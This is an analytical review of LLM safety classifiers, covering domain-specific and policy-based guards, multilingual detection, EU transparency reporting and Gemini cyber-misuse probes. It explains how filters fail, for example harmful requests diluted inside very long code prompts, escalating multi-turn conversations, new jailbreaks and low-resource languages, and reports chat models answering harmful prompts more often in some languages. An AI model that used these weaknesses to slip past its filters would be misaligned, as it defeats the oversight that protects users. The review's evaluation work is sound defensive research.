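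No doctor or lawyer checked the medical and legal labels. The team argues that the close agreement in finance supports those labels too, but the three language models also agreed with one another most often in finance. All three chose the same category for 76% of the financial prompts, 69% of the legal ones and 50% of the medical ones. Some of the disagreements were about which kind of harm a prompt involved rather than whether it was harmful. Still, the medical labels probably needed an expert check more than the financial ones did.

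The experts also applied a narrower rule than the language models. They marked a prompt unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal behaviour or a way around the law. The models' 13 categories include misinformation and unqualified professional advice, which are often legal.

Some of the published examples are contestable under either rule. One prompt labelled "harmful" is about arbitrage betting, in which a gambler backs both sides of a match with different bookmakers. If each bookmaker returns $2.10 for every $1 staked on the winner, staking $100 on each side costs $200 and returns $210 whoever wins. The accompanying explanation cites betting sites' terms of service and includes the caveat that the practice isn't always illegal. Yet two of the labelling models classified an answer about latency arbitrage, which exploits short delays in price updates between markets, as harmless.

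Another example is a question about how to exploit loopholes in strict liability offences, which are crimes that don't require proof of intent. The answer recommends a criminal defence lawyer and warns that exploiting loopholes is unethical, but the dataset labels it "unsafe". A guard trained on this dataset can learn to label such answers the same way, while other guards score lower when their labels differ. Part of ExpGuard's advantage may therefore come from having learned the labelling rule.

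### Domains with their own rules

The right label can also depend on where the chatbot is used. A hospital may want its chatbot to give staff dosing advice that a public chatbot should withhold, and a bank may forbid investment tips that are legal. In these cases, a classifier must account for the organization's rules as well as the technical vocabulary.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) based the test in *GuardSet-X*, later published as *PolyGuard*, on written rules. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains and used language models to extract over 1,000 rules. The legal sources include American bar associations and the British judiciary. The financial sources are five reports from bodies such as the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers. The team used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn these reports into a list of things that language models should not do,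 and then to write five malicious and five harmless requests for each rule.

The table shows F1 and recall for some of the 19 guards tested.

| Guard | Finance, F1 | Finance, recall | Law, F1 | Law, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90.4 | 86.0% | 80.2 | 74.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 77.1% | 76.4 | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.6 | 82.8% | 62.2 | 86.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 60.6% | 56.6 | 65.8% |
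| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.6 | 49.0% | 44.2 | 49.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1.9 | 1.0% | 2.8 | 1.5% |

Half of the examples are harmless, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. None of the Llama Guards reached that score in finance or law. In law, Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall of the 19 guards, but only by flagging a great many harmless examples.

In finance, WildGuard's F1 is similar on this benchmark (86.5) and ExpGuard's test (84.8), but Llama Guard 3's is 49.6 on this benchmark and 74.3 on ExpGuard's. A single benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well a guard handles a whole profession. A guard could also do well in one domain and badly in another. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity but 6.0 on rules from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

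Kang and colleagues also conclude that larger guards are not always better, partly because the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version. But the small guard's F1 was between 46 and 52 in every domain, and its recall was between 43% and 54%. Flipping a coin for each example would give about 50 on both measures. The larger model did worse than guessing on average, so the small guard's higher score is little evidence in favour of small guards.

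The financial rules are less specialised than one might expect from their sources. o4-mini was instructed to skip ordinary compliance duties and keep malicious, illegal or unethical acts, such as insider trading and money laundering. Most firms would prohibit these acts, and a guard that covers fraud should detect many of them. The test is less informative about rules that vary between firms.

A request can also be harmful because it breaches a professional duty, even if its vocabulary is simple. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) contains 275 harmful work assignments for AI agents. One is to write a legal memo that plays down a client's possible violations of privacy law, so that the firm can keep the client's business. Another is to write a social worker's report on a child that omits the child's aggressive behaviour. The harmful part is often a sentence or two in a long and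 otherwise legitimate task. On average, the instructions are at least seven times as long as those in six earlier agent-safety datasets.

Qwen3Guard-8B, which has fixed categories, caught 10.9% of these 275 harmful assignments. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy, caught 50.5%. This suggests that a written policy helps, but the two models also differ in other ways. The set contains no legitimate assignments, so the results don't show how many of those either model would block.

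### Reading a policy or training on labels

A guard that takes the policy as input can adapt to new rules without retraining, which appeals to banks. Bayan Bruss, who leads applied AI research at Capital One, says in UMIACS's *UMD and Capital One Team Reinvent AI Guardrails* that policies change and "you don't want a model that needs retraining every time".

Applying several policies at once is still difficult. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which models received several policies together and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of the texts, the smaller one for 43.6%, and the general model that the larger one is based on for 32.5%, so training on policy-reading helped. The scoring is strict, since a classifier that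 was right 85% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 44% of the time.

Results are better on a single policy. With a short handwritten policy, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 79.9 on ToxicChat, while no guard in ExpGuard's comparison scored above 74.7 on that dataset. The two teams ran their tests separately, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

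Even so, tens of thousands of good labelled examples can produce a better classifier, and OpenAI suggests that training one may be worth the effort for complex risks. The technical part of ExpGuard's training set is close to that scale, with 19,907 examples. Language models wrote and labelled them, which makes such a dataset much cheaper than it once was, but some of the labels are doubtful, so experts still need to check them.

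The choice between a trained classifier and a model that reads a written policy also depends on how stable the rules are. The definition of fraud is unlikely to change much in a year, so a bank can reasonably train a classifier to detect it. A list of products that a chatbot may discuss could change every month, and labelled examples would soon be out of date. OpenAI uses both approaches. Small, fast classifiers decide which content its internal policy-reading model should examine, and that model sometimes finishes its check after the user has received an answer.

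### Overfitting to a policy

The ACL 2026 paper on Augmented Policy Training found that guard models overfit the policies they were trained on, so a guard may keep applying the old rule when a deployer supplies a new one. *GSPR* (2025) raises a similar concern about guards trained on a fixed list of harms, which may mishandle a school's rules on academic integrity.

One response is to train on many different policies. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2026) presents guard models that judge text against a policy the user supplies. Its dataset has 40,000 custom policies, each with simulated conversations that obey or break it. But training on more policies doesn't automatically help a guard generalize. When *UniGuard* (2026) added written policies to a guard's training data, the guard's score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark from the same family of policies but barely changed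 on two others.

Another response is to alter the policies so that the guard has to read them. *AdaGuard* (2026) does this with 10,939 training examples, with policies of one to 100 rules. The simplest alterations change the order of the rules, their identifiers or the length of the policy, for instance by adding relevant rules that the conversation doesn't break. The correct verdict still means the same thing, so a guard that has memorised a rule's position will make mistakes. The DeepSeek model made such a mistake, changing its verdict when a rewritten policy put an exception first.

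Other alterations keep the conversation fixed and change what the policy allows. For example, a bank's chatbot might recommend a bond fund to a customer. Under a policy that bans investment recommendations, the guard should flag the answer. If the policy makes an exception for customers who have completed a risk assessment, and this customer has, the guard should allow it. The text is identical in both cases, so a guard that relies on the wording alone must get one wrong. A third set of alterations keeps the policy and changes a recorded fact, such as whether the user had authorisation or whether the assistant refused.

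This design tests more directly than an ordinary benchmark whether a guard follows the policy, because each pair of examples differs in only one relevant respect. A deployer could build a small version from its own rules. In the bank example, it would add the exception to the policy, then remove it, and check that the verdict changes each time.

A company can also keep several specialised guards and use a router to send each request to the most suitable one, as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes. This avoids making one model learn every profession's rules, but the router must still recognise which profession a request concerns. For example, it must recognise that a request about haircuts, in the financial sense, belongs with the finance guard.

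## Languages and dialects with little training data

A classifier trained mostly in English can catch harmful requests in languages for which it had few or no labelled examples, even though nearly all the words are different. It can do this because it starts from a language model that has already learned from text in many languages.

### How detection carries over between languages

XLM-R, a Meta model pretrained on unlabelled text in 100 languages, is a common starting point for multilingual classifiers. It uses the same parameters for every language, and sentences with the same meaning tend to produce similar activations in different languages. A classifier that learns to use these activations to separate harmful from harmless English text can therefore separate many translations of that text too.

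A simplified model shows how this can fail. Suppose a sentence's activation vector is the sum of a part m that depends on its meaning and a part ℓ that depends on its language and script. A linear classifier with weights w and offset b then gives it the score

score = w·m + w·ℓ + b

If every training example is in English, w·ℓ is the same for all of them, so training doesn't constrain its value for Thai. If it is much lower for Thai, all Thai scores drop and the classifier misses harm. If it is much higher, the classifier flags harmless Thai sentences. A separate threshold for Thai would fix either problem. But if the language model learned too little Thai to represent the meaning properly, m is unreliable and changing the threshold won't help much.

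How well a classifier works in these languages depends a lot on the underlying model. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the same small classifier on text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) from six models and tested it in Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages. F1 ranged from 3.8 with a Cohere model to 66.6 with an OpenAI model. The Cohere model placed Tamil translations far from their English originals, which may explain its low score. But a Snowflake model placed them closer together than OpenAI's did and reached only 41.7. Giving translations similar vectors is therefore not enough for good performance, and the vectors probably also have to preserve the details that make a text harmful.

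### The script shortcut

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an early version of the guard that treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm. Its training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The guard then flagged harmless sentences with near-total confidence, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". In the simplified model, training had made w·ℓ large for Chinese. If the weather sentence scored −3 for its meaning and +5 for its language, the total would be 2, well above a threshold of 0. (MOOD's detectors flagged harmless Swahili for a different reason, since they measure unfamiliarity rather than harm.)

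To keep the classifier from treating a foreign script as a sign of harm, the developers translated each harmful English prompt into 46 languages along with a harmless counterpart on the same topic with similar vocabulary. They also limited how much each language could contribute, because an earlier mix with too many harmless translations had lowered recall in English. In the final data, harmful prompts make up 25% to 36% of each non-English group and 45% of the English prompts, so a foreign script no longer predicts harm.

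Translations were hardest to produce in the languages with the least data. A model asked to translate a harmful prompt into Swahili refused in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data with a harmless label. The developers added a filter for such refusals and another for translations that repeat themselves endlessly, which one model often produced in Yoruba. They also had a language model check that harmful prompts kept their meaning in translation. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so the developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

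The developers tested HaloGuard on PolyGuardPrompts, which has about 29,000 prompts with answers in 17 languages. It combines human-checked translations of WildGuardMix with real multilingual conversations. It is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' policy benchmark, which has a similar name. The table shows the results for HaloGuard's two sizes, 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Languages | FPR, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | FPR, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
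|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The paper calls the last two groups "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but PolyGuardPrompts includes only one language from each, Hindi and Thai. The paper also concludes that every group does much worse than English, but the English false positive rate it uses for comparison, 4.3%, comes from other benchmarks. Only Hindi and Thai have noticeably higher rates than English on the same test. Their non-Latin scripts alone can't explain this, because the rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic were close to the English rate.

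False alarms and misses both rose in Hindi, so the guard is worse at telling harmful Hindi prompts from harmless ones. If it had only given every Hindi prompt a higher score, misses would have fallen. A stricter threshold would therefore not solve the problem. The larger guard raised fewer false alarms in Hindi and Thai but missed more harmful prompts.

The cause of the weaker results on Indic and Southeast Asian languages is unclear. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes them to the small share of harmful prompts in the training data for these groups (28.7% and 30.1%), but the share was even smaller for the groups containing Arabic (27.7%), the European languages (26.7%) and Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), which all did better.

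PolyGuardPrompts may also be an easier test than it looks, because the developers modeled the style of the guard's training prompts on 49,550 WildGuard records, and the test's translations come from WildGuardMix. The paper treats the test as unfamiliar because it shares no English source with the training data. The test omits 30 of the 46 languages, including all seven African ones.

### Trained and untrained languages

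In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) left most languages out of the safety training. They translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, averaged XLM-R's activations for each language and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. They then picked one or two data-rich languages from each cluster, 13 in total, and fine-tuned XLM-R on translations of the Aegis 2.0 dataset into those languages. The paper describes the classifier as supporting 100 languages, but this is the number XLM-R covers, and the tests covered far fewer.

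The table shows F1 for the larger of the two CREST models in English and in some of the 11 low-resource languages absent from its safety training.

| Language | In safety training | Average of six benchmarks | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Slovenian | No | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Javanese | No | 86.3 | 82.2 |
| Marathi | No | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| Thai | No | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Hausa | No | 83.9 | 78.3 |
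| Icelandic | No | 82.6 | 78.0 |
| Average of the 11 | No | 84.8 | 81.3 |

The average loss is 1.6 points across the six benchmarks, but this probably understates the difficulty. Some of the benchmarks, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flags more requests in an unfamiliar language gets a higher F1. The smaller CREST model, for example, scored 91.5 on HarmBench in Javanese and 80.9 in English. Aegis 2.0 measures the effect of language better because it also has harmless examples and its content is familiar from training. The average loss on Aegis 2.0 is 3.9 points.

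Among well-resourced European languages, training on a language made no visible difference to CREST's scores. The larger CREST model's average F1 was between 85.3 and 86.1 in French, Italian and Portuguese, which it had not trained on, and 85.6 in both German and Spanish, which it had. HaloGuard flagged most harmless Thai prompts despite training on Thai, and Bansal and Mishra report only F1, which is not enough to tell whether CREST has the same problem.

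Training on a related language can work as well as training on the target language. A model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, while one trained on Assamese scored 84.7. In Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 86.1 and a model trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. But the Sindhi model did less well across the 15 languages in the Indic cluster, averaging 78.0 compared with 85.6 for the Hindi model.

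Bansal and Mishra also compared models trained on Hindi, Chinese or both. On six languages from the Indic cluster, the Hindi model averaged 86.3 and the Chinese model 82.7. On six from the East and Southeast Asian cluster, the Chinese model led by only 0.8 points. The model trained on both languages did best in both clusters, averaging above 87 in each. Similarity between languages therefore matters, and so does variety, although the model trained on both languages also had more training data.

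### Singapore's mixed speech

Many people mix languages. Singlish, the everyday speech of Singapore, mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil and has its own slang and abbreviations. Each of HaloGuard's translated training prompts is in a single language, so its developers expect it to cover mixtures such as Hinglish (Hindi and English) only partially.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built LionGuard 2 and uses it in government services. It combines OpenAI's embeddings with a small trained classifier of 0.85 million parameters. Most of its 26,207 training texts are comments from Singaporean forums. The rest are texts from public English datasets and comments rewritten as chatbot questions. None are machine translations, and Chinese, Malay and Tamil appear only where people mixed them into Singlish.

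The next table shows F1 on RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark whose Tamil version is a translation.

| Classifier | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | Not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.2 | 47.3 |

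RabakBench favors LionGuard 2, because several members of the LionGuard 2 team also built the benchmark and used the same categories of harm for both. Tan and colleagues matched the other classifiers' categories to their own as well as they could, but differences in rules and thresholds probably account for some of the gap between LionGuard 2 and the other classifiers in Singlish. Those differences are less likely to explain why OpenAI's classifier scored 64.0 in Singlish but 7.4 in Tamil, since its rule and the test's labels were the same in both languages.

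Varying the training data gives better evidence that local speech matters. A classifier trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3, while one of the same design trained only on public English datasets had 45.3. Training on both raised the average to 81.5. Conflicting labels are unlikely to explain much of the 35-point gap, because language models had relabelled the public data under the team's own categories. But the local comments resemble the tests in genre and subject as well as in language, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

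Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate the local comments into Malay and Tamil, but adding the translations to the training data did not help. F1 on the Tamil version of RabakBench fell from 50.9 with Singlish alone to 23.1 with the translations added, and it was 21.2 with translated Tamil alone. After reading samples, the team suspected that the translations had lost the abusive content or got the context wrong.

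CREST, by contrast, was trained on translated data for every language except English and did well. One likely reason is that chatbot conversations in standard English are easier to translate than slang and insults. Another is that most of CREST's non-English tests were also machine translations, so a classifier that had trouble with native writing could still score well.

### Refusals by chat models in ten languages

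Studies of chat models often find that they answer harmful requests more often in languages with little training data. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They ran 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families at up to four randomness settings each, for 61 configurations in total, and collected ten answers to each prompt. GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

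In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave more harmful answers in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations, and two of the five Claude configurations. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 are not independent cases, but the pattern also held for six of the 16 models at their standard settings. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Whether the model understood the prompt explains little of this, because correcting for misunderstanding changed Grok's rates by less than one percentage point. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

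These results describe how chat models respond to harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues did not test separate classifiers, which could show a different pattern.

Their method is more useful for testing classifiers than the rates themselves. It comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. The probability of a safe answer is

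P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's general ability to respond safely is θ, and δ adjusts it for one language. The difficulty of the prompt in English is β, γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the difficulty that one prompt gains in one language. The factor α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

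Suppose α is 2, total ability is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.2. If τ is 0, the probability of a safe answer is σ(1.6), or 83%. If τ is 1.5, it falls to σ(−1.4), or 20%, even though the model and language are the same.

For a classifier, a correct flag would replace a safe answer. A low δ would then indicate that one classifier is weak in a language, and a high γ that the language is hard for all classifiers. A high τ would help the tester find a particular prompt that may be badly translated. Estimating these values requires results from many classifiers on the same prompts. It would also require a separate analysis of harmless prompts, because a classifier that flagged everything in Hindi would otherwise appear to have high ability.

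### Translated and native test data

Zhang and colleagues used τ to look for errors in MultiJail, which its creators said was the work of native translators. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found notable problems in 106 of them (11%), including 40 that were poor or unintelligible. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it, and "drugs" for sale to children had become "medicine". In Chinese, drugging someone's drink had become secretly drinking it. A classifier that passes one of these harmless versions is counted as missing a harmful prompt, as also happens with some of MOOD's jailbreaks.

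Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations don't account for most differences between languages. They can still produce some of the largest differences, and six of the 50 most extreme values involved severe mistranslations. Some prompts are also doubtful in English, where GPT-5.2 judged 45 of the 315 to be harmless or mostly harmless on their face.

Even an accurate translation can change a prompt's cultural meaning or tone. The native speakers looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some prompts mentioned things that mean little abroad, such as American Social Security numbers. In five, the wording seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the original. Zhang and colleagues treat these differences as a plausible but unproven cause because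 the sample is small.

A test set translated from English also lacks any harm that its English-speaking writers did not think of, such as a slur that exists only in Singlish. Tests written locally can include such harms. Bansal and Mishra used one called IndicSafe, on which the larger CREST model had an F1 of 81.8 in the original Indian languages and 84.9 in English translation. Because the two versions have the same content, the language is probably the problem when a classifier catches the English version but misses the original. If it misses both, it may not have learned to detect the harm or may follow a different rule.

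The labeling rule seems to matter more in Cultural Kaleidoscope, whose labels are based on local norms. The larger CREST model scored 56.8, the smaller one 69.4 and Llama Guard 3 only 26.9. WalledGuard, an English-only classifier, scored 67.4, so the test appears to be in English. If so, the low scores have little to do with language.

### Error rates by language under the Digital Services Act

Public benchmarks cover few languages well. Large platforms have far more data on their own errors, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires some of them to publish part of it. Online services must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break down the accuracy indicators by official language of the member states.

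*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) introduced a common template for these reports, and the first ones to use it cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports of eight large platforms and found problems of formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness in all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Earlier studies found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but did not describe those decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

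Platforms' error rates aren't comparable just because they are reported in a common template. A platform can estimate precision by rechecking posts its system removed, but to estimate recall it must also sample posts the system left up, separately in each language. Platforms may sample differently and prohibit different things, so a lower error rate in Polish on one platform doesn't necessarily mean its classifier handles Polish better.

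The duty also covers only the EU's 24 official languages. These include Irish and Maltese, which have little training data, but not Arabic or Turkish, which millions of EU residents speak. The law doesn't require separate figures for dialects or mixed speech either, so a platform could report good accuracy in German without revealing how its system handles Swiss German or a mixture of German and Turkish.

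## Misuse filters on released models and the move from short to long inputs

Even a message in a familiar language can differ from a classifier's training data in length. Programmers paste whole codebases into chatbots, and a classifier trained on short messages may have to find one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless words. Kramár and colleagues studied this problem with their cyberattack probes, which read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The findings informed the probes that Google deployed on Gemini.

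### Attacks that resemble security work

Cyber misuse is a hard test because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. A program's owner or an intruder could ask for help finding its weaknesses, and either request would look much like an everyday programming question. The study therefore includes harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as one about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

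These questions count for little in the study's overall score, a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary messages have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on security questions 2. The researchers reason that real attacks are very rare, so a filter that often interrupted ordinary users would be unusable, while an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. They use the same weights to set each probe's threshold, but the data for that step contain no harmless security questions. The threshold therefore protects ordinary programmers from false alarms much better than security professionals.

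### Long prompts kept for the test

The table shows where each kind of input appears in the study.

| Kind of input | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn conversations, harmful and harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmful and harmless | No | No | Yes |
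| Jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |

The three columns share no prompts. Even the ordinary messages used for training and testing come from different Google products.

To make the long prompts, the researchers placed a short request before, after or between code repositories. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, close to the model's limit, while the short attacks all have fewer than 10,000. The researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they contained requests that also appeared in the training data. The rest are nearly pure examples of familiar harm in a new form, but that form is always a brief harmful request added to code. A long document with harm spread through it, or the record of an agent's tool calls, might give different results.

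The researchers trained the probes without long prompts, but long prompts influenced the design. They devised new types of probe because existing ones failed on long inputs. They also used AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, to compare about 2,500 candidate designs, partly by how well each handled long attacks. A developer could not adapt a design in this way to a kind of input that nobody had thought to test.

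### Averages, maxima and windows

The simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score +6, and all the other tokens in the prompt score −1. With 80 other tokens, the average is

(20 × 6 − 80 × 1) / 100 = +0.4

and a threshold of 0 catches the request. With 9,980 other tokens, the average is

(20 × 6 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99

which is almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The request is just as harmful as before, and the highest token score is still +6. In this example, the average stays above zero only if the prompt has fewer than 120 other tokens.

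An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight. A small neural network first converts each activation vector xⱼ into a new vector yⱼ. Each of several "heads", numbered h, then uses one learned vector qₕ to weight the tokens and another, vₕ, to score them:

score = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) (vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

Suppose a single head gives each harmful token in the example 55 times the weight of a harmless one. The score is then +5.5 in the 100-token prompt but falls to −0.3 in the 10,000-token one. The extra weight only delays the dilution, because every harmless token still gets a small share of the total weight.

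The MultiMax probe keeps only the highest token score for each head:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Adding harmless tokens can no longer lower the score but can raise it. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, independently of the others. A harmless 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, with weights αⱼ proportional to exp(q·yⱼ), the formula is

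score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ ], summing over tokens j = t − 9 to t

If the weights are equal, a window inside the 20-token request averages +6, however long the prompt is. A window with one token that scores +6 and nine that score −1 averages −0.3, so it doesn't trigger an alarm.

### Results by type of input

The next table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears here as a prompted classifier.

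| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% (11–17) | 99.1% (97–100) | 63.3% (57–69) |
| Attention probe | 10.0% (7–13) | 87.9% (83–91) | 35.9% (30–42) |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% (12–19) | 0.4% (0–2) | 30.5% (25–36) |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% (6–12) | 3.0% (1–6) | 26.3% (21–32) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% (6–12) | 6.1% (4–10) | 13.5% (10–18) |

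The FPR on harmless prompts was:

| Classifier | Long code prompts | Short security questions | Multi-turn security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.5% (0.2–1.3) | 11.4% (7–18) | 8.2% (4–18) |
| Attention probe | 0.0% (0–0.5) | 10.1% (6–16) | 3.3% (1–11) |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% (6.1–9.8) | 4.7% (2–9) | 3.3% (1–11) |
| Rolling-window probe | 1.2% (0.7–2.3) | 6.7% (4–12) | 11.5% (6–22) |
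| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% (0.3–1.6) | 14.1% (9–21) | 19.7% (12–31) |

The brackets contain approximate 95% confidence intervals. The paper gives no error bars for individual types of input, so the intervals are based on counts inferred from its percentages, which match whole numbers of prompts out of 231 long attacks, 259 multi-turn attacks and 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, among others. The paper lists larger test sets (1,718 long attacks and 320 multi-turn attacks), which would make the intervals narrower. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the run that did best on the data for setting the threshold.

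As in the tests on left-out datasets, good results on familiar input did not rule out failure on unfamiliar input. The mean probe caught 86% of short attacks but only two of the 231 long ones. The attention probe caught 12% of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. Missed attacks are what we would expect from dilution, but they contradict the paper's statement that the problem with attention probes on long inputs is too many false alarms.

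MultiMax caught nearly every long attack, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% on ordinary short messages to 7.8% on long ones. A 20-head version flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The rolling-window probe kept both missed attacks and false positives low. In resampled comparisons of overall error, it beat the mean, attention and MultiMax probes more than 99% of the time, so its lead is unlikely to come from a lucky training run.

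Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. On public datasets where the training and test texts were similar, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs. The new designs therefore seem to help mainly with input lengths absent from the training data, and a developer whose inputs are all short has little reason to adopt them.

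Length also affected language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4% of long attacks. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4% of long attacks, compared with 11.4% of short ones. The researchers tried eight other versions of the instructions on short prompts, and none reduced both misses and false alarms.

The results also depend on how the researchers weighted the errors. They raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because the probes were missing so many. With the original weight, the rolling-window probe missed 10.0% of long attacks instead of 3.0%, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of long harmless prompts instead of 1.2%. Parts of the paper describe the best probes as better than the language models, but the rolling-window probe had an overall error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. The probe's main advantage is that it takes very little compute to run.

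### Multi-turn conversations and deliberate evasion

None of the classifiers handled multi-turn conversations well. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of the attacks. Flash missed fewer but flagged about a fifth of the harmless security conversations. The probe with the lowest miss rate, 2.7%, flagged 70% of the harmless conversations.

In these multi-turn attacks, the conversation starts out harmless or ambiguous and becomes openly malicious. A probe can in principle detect this, because the activations at each token also reflect the earlier text. But only 41 of the 3,175 examples in the final training set were multi-turn attacks, so the experiment can't show whether probes are poorly suited to such conversations or just needed more examples. The attacks also imitate attempts to get past a filter, so they combine an unfamiliar format with evasion.

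The rolling-window probe and Flash both missed more attacks when the jailbreaks were new. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks and 42.5% of a newly generated set, while Flash missed 8.7% and 20.7%. A low miss rate on known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about new ones, and Kramár and colleagues regard attacks that adapt to the defence as an unsolved problem.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

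The study's cascade decides which messages are uncertain by comparing the probe's score p with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If p ≤ τ₁, the system treats the message as harmless.
- If τ₁ < p < τ₂, the language model decides.
- If p ≥ τ₂, the system flags the message.

In the setting that Kramár and colleagues highlight, the rolling-window probe sent 8% of messages to Flash, and the combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone. This is possible because the two make different mistakes. Past a certain point, sending more messages to Flash raised the error again. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the combination's advantage could be due to chance.

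The paper is inconsistent about the cost. An appendix gives the share of messages sent to Flash as about 3% instead of 8%, and the introduction describes a cascade that outperforms Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all messages were equally long and the probe cost nothing, a fiftieth would mean sending only 2% of messages, so the introduction may describe a cheaper setting.

The share of messages sent to the language model can also be a misleading measure of the compute used. The model has to read 900 times as much text to check a 900,000-token prompt as a 1,000-token one. If the probe were uncertain mainly about long prompts, checking 8% of messages with the language model could take most of the compute needed to check them all.

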